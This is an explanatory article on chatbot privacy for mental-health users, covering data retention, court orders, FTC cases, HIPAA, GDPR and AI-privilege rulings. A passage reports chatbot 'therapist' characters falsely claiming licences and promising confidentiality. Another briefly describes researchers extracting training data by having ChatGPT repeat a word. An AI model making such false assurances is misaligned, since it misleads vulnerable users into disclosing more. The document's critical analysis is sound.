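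| A temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days; no training | No training | 72 hours; no training |
| Use for training | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| Copies that can last longer | De-identified training copies | Training copies for up to 5 years, flagged chats for up to 2, their safety scores for up to 7 | Chats that people have reviewed, for up to 3 years |

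All three companies also make exceptions for legal obligations and for security or abuse.

### Memory, safety checks and human readers

Many services also save facts from chats in a separate memory, so that users don't have to repeat themselves. People who use a chatbot for support often value this, but it carries a disclosure into unrelated conversations. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from old chats to personalise new ones. The teacher's drinking could affect an answer about a staff party, perhaps while a colleague is looking at the screen. She can edit the memory, delete the chat it came from, or use a temporary chat for anything she doesn't want carried into later chats. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't add to its memory either, but OpenAI says a personalised one can still use older memories unless the user turns this off at the start.

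Google's records also include chat summaries, "personalised insights" and the steps of the model's reasoning. They could contain a guess that the teacher was once in hospital with a mental illness, even though she never typed that she was.

Automated systems check chats for misuse, and users can't switch them off. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms. It can also share data with authorities to protect someone's safety, and alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's. The two-year and seven-year retention periods for Claude apply when Anthropic's system flags a chat as breaking its usage policy. A plain disclosure of suicidal thoughts shouldn't count as a violation, but an automatic classifier could flag one by mistake.

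People also read some chats. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to do so to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or improve the models, and it logs all such access. Opting out of training stops only the review done to improve the models. At Google, reviewers assess whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before an outside contractor sees it, but that step alone doesn't remove names such as "Daniel Marsh" and "Millbrook Hospital" from the text. Turning off "Keep activity" stops review for product improvement but not for safety.

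Both companies ask users not to enter anything sensitive or confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That advice is close to useless for someone seeking therapy, because the sensitive information is what they need help with.

### What a training setting can undo

A user can turn off training for future chats, but can't remove a chat from a model already trained on it. Anthropic states that if someone withdraws permission, their data stays in finished models and in training runs already under way. The company can also use chats for model improvement despite an opt-out if its systems flag them for safety review or the user reports them, according to a clause of its privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of such documents.

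Users can easily overlook that rating a reply may extend how long a company keeps their chats. When a Gemini user has "Keep activity" off, Google keeps her chats for three days. But if she rates a reply, even with a thumbs-up because it was kind, Google collects the last 24 hours of her chats along with the rating and may keep them for up to three years. Anthropic keeps the data attached to feedback for five years.

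De-identification cuts the link between a chat and the user's account. This makes it harder for a reviewer to learn who wrote the chat, but it also means the user can no longer have it deleted, because the company needs that link to find it. Google gives this reason for keeping reviewed chats after users delete their activity.

Deletion works in most ordinary cases. According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and completed 98% of them at least in part. But deleting a chat may leave related material behind. In ChatGPT, a file saved to the user's library stays there until she deletes it separately, so a journal she uploaded for the chatbot to read could easily remain after she deletes the conversation about it. Once she deletes the file, OpenAI's backups may hold it for up to 30 more days.

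### Connected apps and agents

A disclosure could travel further in 2026, as more chatbots became personal agents that read a user's mail, browse websites and buy things. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes a revision of July 8, 2026 that added details of what Claude shares with connected services and receives from them. Google's agent can work in a remote browser that holds the cookies for sites where the user has logged in. To finish a task, the agent may pass the user's name, address or sensitive information to other companies.

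Suppose the teacher asks an agent to find her a therapist. It might check her calendar, search for clinics and fill in an intake form that asks about alcohol. The clinic, the booking service and the calendar provider would each hold part of what she disclosed under their own policies. Google warns that Gemini can make purchases or share data unexpectedly, and tells users to supervise it closely. Users can choose how often it asks for permission and stop it during a task.

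Users can't combine the agent with Google's shortest retention period because tasks in the remote browser require "Keep activity" to be on. That setting also allows Google to train on the chats and have people review them. When a ChatGPT user disconnects Gmail, OpenAI loses access to new messages but keeps chats that already drew on old messages until the user deletes those chats.

### Business and health accounts

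OpenAI doesn't train on chats from its business, education and healthcare workspaces by default, but the organisation that runs the workspace gains power over them. Administrators of ChatGPT business accounts may read a user's chats, including an employee's complaints about her manager. With Gemini, the administrator of a work or school account controls the activity settings, and Google warns that users may be unable to see how long it keeps their chats.

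Health products and policies from AI companies don't necessarily cover a personal conversation about health. ChatGPT for Healthcare is a workspace for organisations, which set their own retention periods. Someone who discusses depression in a personal ChatGPT account gets the ordinary consumer rules. Anthropic has had a separate policy for consumer health data since January 2026, but it applies to people in US states with laws on such data who connect outside health apps to Claude. Typing the same facts into a chat doesn't make the policy apply.

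The maker of a therapy product often rents its language model from another company through an API, a connection between programs, so users need to know what both companies store. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for API traffic, though customers can negotiate an agreement for Anthropic to retain nothing. The therapy company may still keep its own transcripts for years.

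Such agreements may not be available for the strongest models. lebovic's forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quotes an Anthropic rule requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to its "Mythos-class" models, for safety purposes only. A clinic that insists on zero retention might have to use a weaker model.

### When a court stopped deletion

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs, who were suing over copyright, wanted the chats as possible evidence. Lubbe and Epstein (2025), in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy*, pointed out that OpenAI would now keep even the temporary chats of sexual assault survivors who had confided in ChatGPT before deciding whether to tell anyone else.

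According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions and most API customers. Enterprise and Edu accounts were exempt, so a student's chats could be deleted if she used a university account but not if she used a free one. The order also didn't affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Lubbe and Epstein's statement that the order covered every message was therefore slightly too broad.

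OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. On October 22, the company said it still held some user data from April to September, which the *Times* continued to demand. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and OpenAI was no longer required to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In November, the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a separate sample of 20 million de-identified chats, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

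People who deleted chats that summer had followed the instructions. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days had always included an exception for legal obligations, but few users would have expected a newspaper's copyright claim to trigger it.

### Therapy data in advertising

Companies have also passed on mental-health data without a court order. The best-documented cases come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. In March 2023 it accused BetterHelp, a company that matches clients with human counsellors online, of sharing data for advertising after promising to keep it private. New customers answered a questionnaire on topics including depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. According to the complaint, BetterHelp gave questionnaire information, email addresses and IP addresses to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest.

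According to the FTC, BetterHelp gave Facebook customers' email addresses and the fact that they had been in therapy before, and asked it to find similar people and show them BetterHelp's advertisements. This brought in tens of thousands of paying users. Facebook could learn something sensitive without seeing anything from a session, because an address on the list showed that its owner had sought therapy. BetterHelp also set no limits on how recipients could use the data for their own purposes.

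BetterHelp called sharing health data for advertising an "industry-standard practice" (Fortune, 2023). If that is accurate, the problem extends beyond BetterHelp. In July 2023, the FTC finalized an order requiring the company to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds, stop the practice and tell the recipients to delete the data they had.

Cerebral settled similar charges in April 2024. The Markup (2024) describes the company as best known for counselling and prescriptions for conditions such as anxiety and depression. The complaint alleged that it had shared the data of nearly 3.2 million people with companies including Snapchat, LinkedIn and TikTok, according to Hospital Management. It had also posted unsealed promotional cards that revealed treatment details of more than 6,000 patients, and let former employees keep access to user data. The FTC announced that Cerebral would pay more than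 $7 million. According to Healthcare Dive, this consisted of nearly $5.1 million in refunds and $2 million of a $10 million penalty, the rest of which the company couldn't afford.

Both companies employed human clinicians, so having a human therapist doesn't guarantee that the company providing the therapy will keep disclosures private. Chatbot companies now have a similar commercial incentive. OpenAI began showing advertisements to US users of ChatGPT in February 2026, and its September policy allows it to personalise them for people on the Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. It also receives information from advertisers, such as what a user has bought. *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, a WIRED story, reports that OpenAI had also switched on by default the settings for marketing its own products elsewhere.

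These practices differ from what the FTC alleged against BetterHelp. OpenAI states that it doesn't share conversations with advertisers or sell user data, and *OpenAI's Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds* reports that the company has promised to keep advertisements out of conversations on sensitive subjects. Keeping that promise depends on software recognising a sensitive subject, which is hard when the user has typed only "I can't do this any more". Anthropic keeps Claude free of advertisements. Google doesn't use Gemini chats to choose advertisements, but says it will announce any change to that policy. Ofonagoro (2026), in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*, reports that some US lawmakers have proposed banning the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems.

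### Chats that users published by accident

In July 2025 Fast Company found about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about mental health. ChatGPT lets users create a web link to a conversation, for instance to show it to a friend. At the time, the sharing window also had a box that made the chat "discoverable", which allowed search engines to find and list the page. OpenAI soon removed the option and worked with search engines to take the pages down.

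Those users had ticked a box that made their shared conversations searchable, but many people don't read such boxes closely, and somebody sending a painful conversation to her sister has no reason to want it in a search engine. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, didn't offer the choice. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Grok's share button had published more than 370,000 conversations where search engines could find them.

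A newer Gemini feature carries a similar risk. It lets users build and share small apps, called Canvas apps. If someone makes a mood diary this way and a friend writes in it, the maker can see the entries and store them anywhere. Google warns that anyone with the app's public link can also read and change the entries.

### Theft, including from human therapists

The worst known leak of therapy records came from Vastaamo, a Finnish company that ran psychotherapy centres, and didn't involve chatbots. Vastaamo kept its therapists' notes in a central database that was poorly protected from the internet. An intruder copied the records of about 33,000 patients and in 2020 demanded a ransom of about €450,000 in bitcoin. When the company didn't pay, he published some patients' notes, then wrote to individual patients demanding €200 each, or €500 if they delayed. A Finnish court convicted a man of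 the crimes in 2024.

Vastaamo's therapists owed their patients confidentiality, and the regulator could fine the company for failing to protect the records, but the intruder still got in. A fair comparison is therefore between a chatbot's security and that of an actual clinic. A large technology company may well have better engineers than a clinic, but it also holds far more records. Its chat histories contain the client's exact words, whereas a therapist usually writes a summary of each session.

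Chatbot services have also had leaks. In March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, perhaps the first message of a new one. The title alone could have been revealing for someone who had opened a chat by typing "My husband drinks". The fault also exposed payment details of 1.2% of subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

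CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. The centre said that the attacks used existing methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is mixed news for a small clinic or a young therapy company, since Vastaamo failed at this kind of routine protection.

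### What a model can memorise

A model trained on a message can sometimes repeat it to a stranger. One way for a model to get better at predicting the next token is to learn the text by heart. The probability of reproducing a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>

Suppose a person's name and workplace take up eight tokens in the training data. A model that has only learned what such sentences look like might give each correct token a probability of 0.1, and would then produce all eight about once in 100 million attempts. If it has memorised them and gives each a probability of 0.9, it will produce all eight 43% of the time. Repetition in the training data makes memorisation much more likely, so developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters might miss the near-duplicates created when a client retells the same story in 30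 conversations.

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce passages from its training data. They generated a large amount of text, checked 1,800 passages that looked memorized and confirmed that 604 came from the training data, including one with a person's name, address and telephone number. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, from which they recovered more than 10,000 training passages for about $200.

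Both teams confirmed the text they extracted by matching it against known training data or text from the web, so neither study shows that anyone has extracted a private conversation. The risk that a model will reveal any one message from a huge training set is probably small. That risk grows when a company trains a model on a narrow collection of intimate texts, and therapy companies own such collections.

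Talkspace, a US online-therapy company, announced in 2025 that it was developing a language model for mental health with de-identified data from its own service. Such data can also be used outside mental health care. In January 2022 Politico revealed that Crisis Text Line, a charity that counsels people in crisis by text message, had shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had founded to sell customer-service software. The charity ended the arrangement within days. Its users had formally agreed to long terms of service, but someone writing to a suicide line cannot be expected to read them closely.

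Companies defend these uses by pointing out that they remove names first. Yim, Muran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale* that someone may still be able to identify the client in a de-identified therapy transcript, particularly by combining it with other data. The researchers tested whether ChatGPT could rate how deeply clients explore their feelings, and they avoided this problem by giving it 79 transcripts from a published training manual.

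## Who owes confidentiality, and what a court can obtain

The FTC took action against BetterHelp because the company had broken its promise to keep customers' answers private. A therapist who sold her notes would be in trouble even if she had promised nothing, because confidentiality is part of her job. Her duty has several parts, and different people enforce them.

### The layers of a therapist's duty

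The ethical codes of professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association require members to protect what clients tell them. The state board that licenses a therapist can withdraw her licence if she breaks a confidence, which could end her career. The client can also sue her for the harm. Health-privacy law limits what she or her clinic may do with the records, and privilege lets clients keep what they told their therapist out of court.

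Only privilege reliably prevents a court from obtaining a therapist's confidential records. Without it, a court can order the therapist to produce them, and she doesn't breach her duty of confidentiality by obeying.

How much each layer covers depends mostly on whether a professional is involved. The table describes US law except where it mentions the European Union.

| Layer | General-purpose chatbot | Therapy product | Clinician's tool |
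|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical code | No | Only for clinicians who treat its users | Yes, through the clinician |
| Licence that a board can withdraw | No | Only for clinicians who treat its users | Yes, the clinician's |
| Liability to the client | Under contract, consumer and general injury law | The same, plus malpractice if a clinician treats the user | Malpractice and breach of confidence, against the clinician |
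| Health-privacy law | HIPAA generally no; FTC breach rule possibly; EU law yes | HIPAA only if it works for a covered provider or plan; FTC breach rule often; EU law yes | HIPAA if it covers the clinician; EU law yes |
| Privilege | No | Only for treatment by a licensed therapist | Probably for what the client tells the clinician; unsettled for the tool's own logs |

A therapist who pastes a client's history into a personal chatbot account may have breached her duty of confidentiality, even if the chatbot's maker has done nothing wrong.

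Licensing law might still apply to a company that offers treatment without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental-health struggles. But a ban on unlicensed treatment wouldn't require the company to keep his conversations confidential.

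### What a company's promise is worth

Ira Robbins points out in *Against an AI Privilege* that a therapist who hears a disclosure has a duty to keep it secret, and that her profession can discipline her for breaking that duty. A chatbot company makes its commitments in terms of service that it writes and can change, including any exceptions, whereas a therapist can't allow herself to share sessions with advertisers by changing her own privacy policy.

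A contract can even help the company against the user. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). This argument is not a ruling, but it shows what a user may face if she tries to enforce her expectations rather than the written terms.

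Where the terms do favour her, she can sue for breach of contract, for example if a company trains on her chats after promising not to. She will often struggle to prove a financial loss, since shame and worry are hard to value in money. Consumer law avoids some of that difficulty, because the FTC can act against a deceptive privacy claim without showing what each customer lost. But the FTC usually acts after the data has been shared, and a partial refund doesn't undo the disclosure to Facebook of who had been in therapy.

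It is sometimes unclear what a company has promised. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* found some 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026. According to their App Store labels, several did not share identifiable data with advertisers, but their companies' privacy policies described such sharing. Two app makers replied that their policies were mistaken and promised to correct them.

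### False claims to be a therapist

The American Psychological Association has accused chatbot companies of "passing themselves off as trained mental health providers" and asked the FTC to investigate, Scientific American reports. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained to regulators about user-made "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. They alleged that some of these characters claimed professional licences and assured users of confidentiality, even though the platforms' terms let the companies use the chats.

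A language model playing a therapist will tend to say that sessions are confidential, because its training text contains many therapists who tell new clients this. It can do so even if nobody at the company wrote the sentence. The effect on the user is as bad as that of a deliberate lie, because she may disclose more if she relies on a promise that nobody intends to keep. An evaluator can easily test for this by asking the chatbot, early and late in a long conversation, whether it has a licence and who can read the chat.

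Calling a service "therapy" does little to show whether it owes users confidentiality. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told KFF Health News that the term isn't legally protected, so anyone can claim to provide therapy, although a few states now restrict such claims. The privacy policy of one app, OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, disclaims diagnosis and treatment. This helps the company argue that it was never a therapist, even though the app's name attracts people looking for one.

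### HIPAA depends on who holds the data

HIPAA applies to particular kinds of organisations, regardless of how sensitive the information they hold is. In *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, a guide published by an app maker, Moen (2026) lists them as health plans, clearinghouses (which process claims data) and providers who bill. More exactly, the law covers providers who electronically send certain transactions, such as insurance claims. It also binds contractors that handle patients' information for any of these organisations.

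HIPAA can protect one copy of a fact and not another, depending on who holds it. If the teacher who drinks in secret mentions her drinking to ChatGPT on her personal account, HIPAA doesn't apply. If she tells a therapist who bills her insurer electronically, it does. If that therapist uses a language model to write up the session, HIPAA still applies, and the therapist needs a contract that binds the model's supplier to protect the record. If the teacher then downloads the record and uploads it to her own ChatGPT account to ask what it means, HIPAA protects the clinic's copy but not hers.

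A human therapist who takes only cash and never sends an electronic claim may also fall outside HIPAA, but her ethical code, her licence and her clients' privilege are unaffected. HIPAA therefore isn't a good measure of whether someone owes confidentiality. Some users believe it covers ChatGPT, but even if it did, it wouldn't keep their chats out of court, because it allows disclosures that a judge orders.

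### The FTC's breach rule

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that keep a "personal health record". This is an electronic record of a person's identifiable health information that can draw on more than one source and that the person controls or the company manages mainly for them. If data from the record gets out without the person's authorisation, the company must tell them and the FTC. If the breach affects 500 or more people in one state, the company must also tell the news media.

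A breach under the rule includes a company's own unauthorised sharing as well as theft by a hacker. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription-discount company that had shared users' health information with advertising companies. An amended version, in force since July 29, 2024, made clear that the rule can cover health apps.

A therapy app that combines a mood diary with sleep data from a watch fits the definition of a health record fairly well. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is a harder case. It may hold more about a user's mental health than any mood diary, but its maker can argue that chats aren't a health record. That argument weakens if the user connects her medical records. Even where the notification rule applies, it mainly ensures that people find out about a breach. It doesn't require a company to keep information confidential as a therapist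 would, and a company may try to avoid the rule by getting users to authorise the sharing in advance.

### Health data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts data about a person's physical or mental health in a special category, which organisations may process only on certain grounds. For a chatbot company, the most likely ground is the user's explicit consent. The rule applies equally to general-purpose chatbots, therapy apps and clinics. Regulators can fine a company that breaks it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

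Health data is a broad legal category. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an online order for medicines sold only through pharmacies counts as health data, because it allows conclusions about the customer's health. By the same reasoning, the teacher's remark about going "away again" probably counts, though she named no illness. But information about her husband's drinking may be his health data, and she can't give explicit consent for him.

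The GDPR gives users rights to see and delete their data, limits the purposes for which companies may use it, and makes companies answerable for how they handle disclosures. It doesn't impose a therapist's duty of secrecy on companies. That duty usually comes from national law. In Germany, for example, a psychotherapist who reveals a patient's secret without authority commits a crime. The GDPR also allows the use of health data where a legal claim requires it, so it doesn't by itself prevent a court from obtaining a chat.

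Robbins finds it significant that even the EU, with its strict data rights, created no courtroom privilege for AI conversations. This is weak evidence, because the GDPR didn't create a privilege for human therapists either. EU countries handle privilege in their own rules of evidence and procedure.

### *Jaffee v. Redmond*

A therapy client can keep her sessions out of US federal court because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). On June 27, 1991, Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, answered a call about a fight and shot and killed Ricky Allen. She testified that he was about to stab someone, but his relatives testified that he was unarmed when he came out of the building.

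The administrator of Allen's estate sued Redmond for using excessive force. During the case, the administrator learned that Redmond had since attended about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker, and asked for Beyer's notes. The judge ordered Beyer to hand them over. She and Redmond refused, so he told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond. The jury awarded the estate $545,000.

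An appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that a doctor can often treat a physical illness using an examination and test results, but a psychotherapist depends on the patient's willingness to speak frankly about memories and fears. Even the possibility of disclosure in court might stop the patient from speaking, which would harm both treatment and the public's interest in mental health.

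Stevens also argued that courts would lose little evidence, because patients who feared disclosure wouldn't make damaging admissions to begin with. As further support, he noted that all 50 states and the District of Columbia already had some form of the privilege.

The Court held that the privilege covers "confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and her patients" during diagnosis or treatment. The appeals court wanted judges to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. Justice Stevens rejected this approach because a patient has to know before she speaks whether the privilege will protect what she says. He quoted an earlier ruling that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

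Justice Scalia dissented. He wrote that people had always taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, and that none of those conversations was privileged. He asked how psychotherapy had become a thriving practice before the privilege existed if patients needed it so badly. It's a good question, because the majority relied heavily on professional opinion and the states' agreement and had no measure of how many patients would have kept silent without the privilege.

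The psychotherapist-patient privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it. In *Ian McLaughlin v. Lily Chin* (2025), a therapist refused to produce his therapy notes. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agreed that the privilege applied but ordered him to produce the notes because his client hadn't objected. According to the legal reference text *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, a client can also lose the privilege by voluntarily disclosing the communication to a third party. A client who tells a chatbot what she and her therapist discussed could therefore be putting the privilege at risk.

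### *United States v. Heppner*

Thirty years later, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) considered whether a different privilege, the one between lawyer and client, covers conversations with a chatbot. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers hadn't suggested it. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

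Heppner claimed privilege. He had given Claude information from his lawyers, he wanted the results in order to talk to them, and he later shared the documents with them. Rakoff ruled against him on February 10, 2026 and published his reasons a week later:

- Claude isn't a lawyer. Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the claim by itself, adding that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".
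- The exchanges weren't confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy at the time, the company collected users' inputs and Claude's replies, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
- Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice in the sense that the privilege requires. Rakoff found this a closer question, but Heppner had acted on his own initiative and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

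Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it didn't apply, because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. He added in a footnote that even if some of the information had been privileged, Heppner gave up that privilege by typing it into Claude. Heppner was convicted at trial in May.

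Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant would lose the privilege by using an AI translator to communicate with a lawyer. The ruling's confidentiality ground looks too broad. Email companies also store messages and hand them to the authorities when the law requires it, yet emailing a lawyer doesn't normally destroy the privilege. AI companies differ from email companies in training on the messages, but many users can switch that off. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026) interprets the ruling as specific to its facts, including the consumer product's terms and the fact that counsel hadn't directed its use.

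*Heppner* didn't concern therapy, so it applies here only by analogy. A general-purpose chatbot isn't a licensed psychotherapist, and under *Jaffee* that alone would probably defeat a claim of privilege. The confidentiality question would be much the same as in *Heppner*. The user's purpose might favour privilege, since someone who opens a therapy app may well be seeking treatment, even if the app's terms say it doesn't provide any.

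Rakoff conceded that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have acted as their agent, much as an accountant sometimes does for a lawyer. A therapist who asks a client to practise an exercise with a chatbot between sessions could try the same argument. The argument would be stronger if the therapist's clinic supplied the chatbot under a contract that kept the logs confidential. No court appears to have decided such a case.

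### Rulings that protected AI chats

Other judges have protected AI conversations, but as work product. On the same day that Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal court in Michigan decided *Warner v. Gilbarco*, whose plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The judge wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons". The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* explains that a litigant loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or doing something close to that.

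In March a federal court in Colorado reached a similar result in *Morgan v. V2X*. In June a Texas judge followed both decisions and rejected Rakoff's reasoning, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). But he required the plaintiff to disclose which of the other side's documents it had shared with ChatGPT and to produce some pages that weren't work product.

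A New York state judge went further the next day and blocked a lending company's subpoena to OpenAI itself. The company sought the prompts, uploads and replies of its former president, who was representing himself. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) quotes the Colorado court's view that a platform's data collection "does not eliminate all expectations of privacy". That is hard to reconcile with Rakoff's view of confidentiality.

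Work-product protection has limits even for litigants. New England Biz Law Update (2026) describes a case in which a man emailed loan documents to his girlfriend, who ran them through ChatGPT and sent him a draft letter. Judge Debra Squires-Lee held that the doctrine didn't protect the results.

These rulings do little for someone who uses a chatbot for mental-health support. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, and a person seeking emotional support usually isn't preparing for one. Oddly, a court may therefore protect the prompts a businessman wrote to plan his defence but order a depressed person to hand over messages seeking support.

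### Intimate chats that reached a court

The closest thing to a therapy case so far involved a teenager known in court papers as R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over social-media addiction and mental-health problems. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that the defence put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT into the public record. In one, he asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. Three of the companies settled, and the claim against Meta was dropped. His lawyer said the logs did not affect the outcome.

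A human therapist's notes might not have stayed private either. People who sue over their own mental health put it in dispute, and US courts disagree about how much of the privilege they give up by doing so. But R.K.C. could at least have argued that the privilege protected a therapist's notes.

Victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company hadn't shown compelling reasons to seal the ChatGPT logs of the shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). She allowed only narrow redactions, such as tactical advice and some identifying details, and set December 8 for the release.

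The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that, for Judge Corley, a central issue was how ChatGPT had dealt with someone who described herself as a minor with mental-health difficulties. Corley also rejected OpenAI's argument that federal communications-privacy law applied to the accounts. That law generally stops email companies from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, so her view could affect many other users if judges extend it to chatbots in general. But the dispute was about sealing evidence rather than privilege, and the public interest in a mass shooting is unusually strong.

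Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. Police and litigants surely obtained logs in more cases, since they don't present everything they obtain, but 12 is a small number for a technology with so many users. OpenAI gave data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

Police and opposing lawyers can often get chats from the user instead of the company. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people let the police search their phones when asked. In one such search, Missouri police found a student's messages to ChatGPT about smashing cars. In a civil case, the opposing side can demand relevant chats from the user. In a custody dispute, for example, the lawyer for the teacher's husband could ask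 for what she had typed about her drinking, and she would have to produce it or find a legal ground for refusing. This would be true even if the company kept nothing on its servers, as long as the conversation was still on her phone.

### Whether AI conversations should have a privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the law to change. In 2025 he wrote that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because doing so is in its own interest, and that conversations with AI need "the same level of protection". *Jaffee* supports his position better than this comparison does. The Supreme Court included social workers in the privilege partly because their clients often couldn't afford a psychiatrist, and many people who confide in chatbots can't either. Stevens's argument about evidence also applies. If the teacher knows that a court could read her chats, she may never mention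 the drinking, in which case the court would learn nothing about it and she would get no help.

Robbins replies that a privilege needs a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty on the listener, communication for a protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. He thinks AI conversations have none of these. He also expects abuse, since litigants could pass documents through a chatbot to hide them, and companies could advertise a "confidential therapist" without taking better care of the data. Above all, he thinks a privilege would mainly protect companies from scrutiny.

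The human relationship he requires is a feature of existing privileges, but a legislature could create a privilege without it. His point about duty is harder to answer, because a privilege only restricts what courts can obtain. If the company has no duty of its own, it could remain free to train on a conversation or share it with a business partner, while a judge deciding who should care for a child couldn't see it.

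How much the privilege could obstruct scrutiny of the company depends on who holds it. If it belonged to the user, as it does to the patient in therapy, she could waive it to sue the company. That would not have helped the Tumbler Ridge families, because the privilege would have belonged to the person who killed their relatives, and OpenAI was already trying to keep the logs sealed.

Neither side has good evidence about how a privilege affects candour. Robbins notes that people already disclose sensitive things to services without a privilege, much as Scalia noted that therapy had flourished without one. But some of those people wrongly believe that the law protects them, so their openness doesn't show how they would behave if they knew it didn't.

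Robbins prefers narrower laws for mental-health and crisis uses. Legislatures could require companies to keep conversations only briefly, undergo independent audits, and train on sensitive conversations only if the user opts in. Regulators could treat a false claim of confidentiality or privilege as a deceptive practice. Courts could still obtain chats, but a judge could first review them privately, remove irrelevant passages and limit who sees the rest.

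Restricting what companies do with every conversation would do more for most users than a privilege, because few conversations reach a court. But a judge would still decide afterwards whether the need for evidence outweighed the user's privacy, so users wouldn't have the certainty that the Court considered essential in *Jaffee*, where it rejected that kind of balancing for human therapists.

A legislature could offer that certainty to a smaller group by extending the therapist's privilege to chatbots that a licensed clinician prescribes and supervises, if the system bars the supplier from using the data. The clinician would then owe the client a duty of confidentiality, and a licensing board could punish a breach. People who confide in a chatbot because they can't get a clinician would still have no privilege.

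## When suicide risk or a threat to others overrides confidentiality

The Supreme Court created the privilege in *Jaffee*, but Justice Stevens wrote in a footnote that it must give way if a therapist can avert a serious threat of harm to the patient or someone else only by disclosing it. A therapist's duty of confidentiality has a similar exception and several others. She may share information if the client agrees, and she must obey valid court orders and report suspected child abuse under US state laws. A careful therapist explains these limits at the first session, before the client says anything she might regret.

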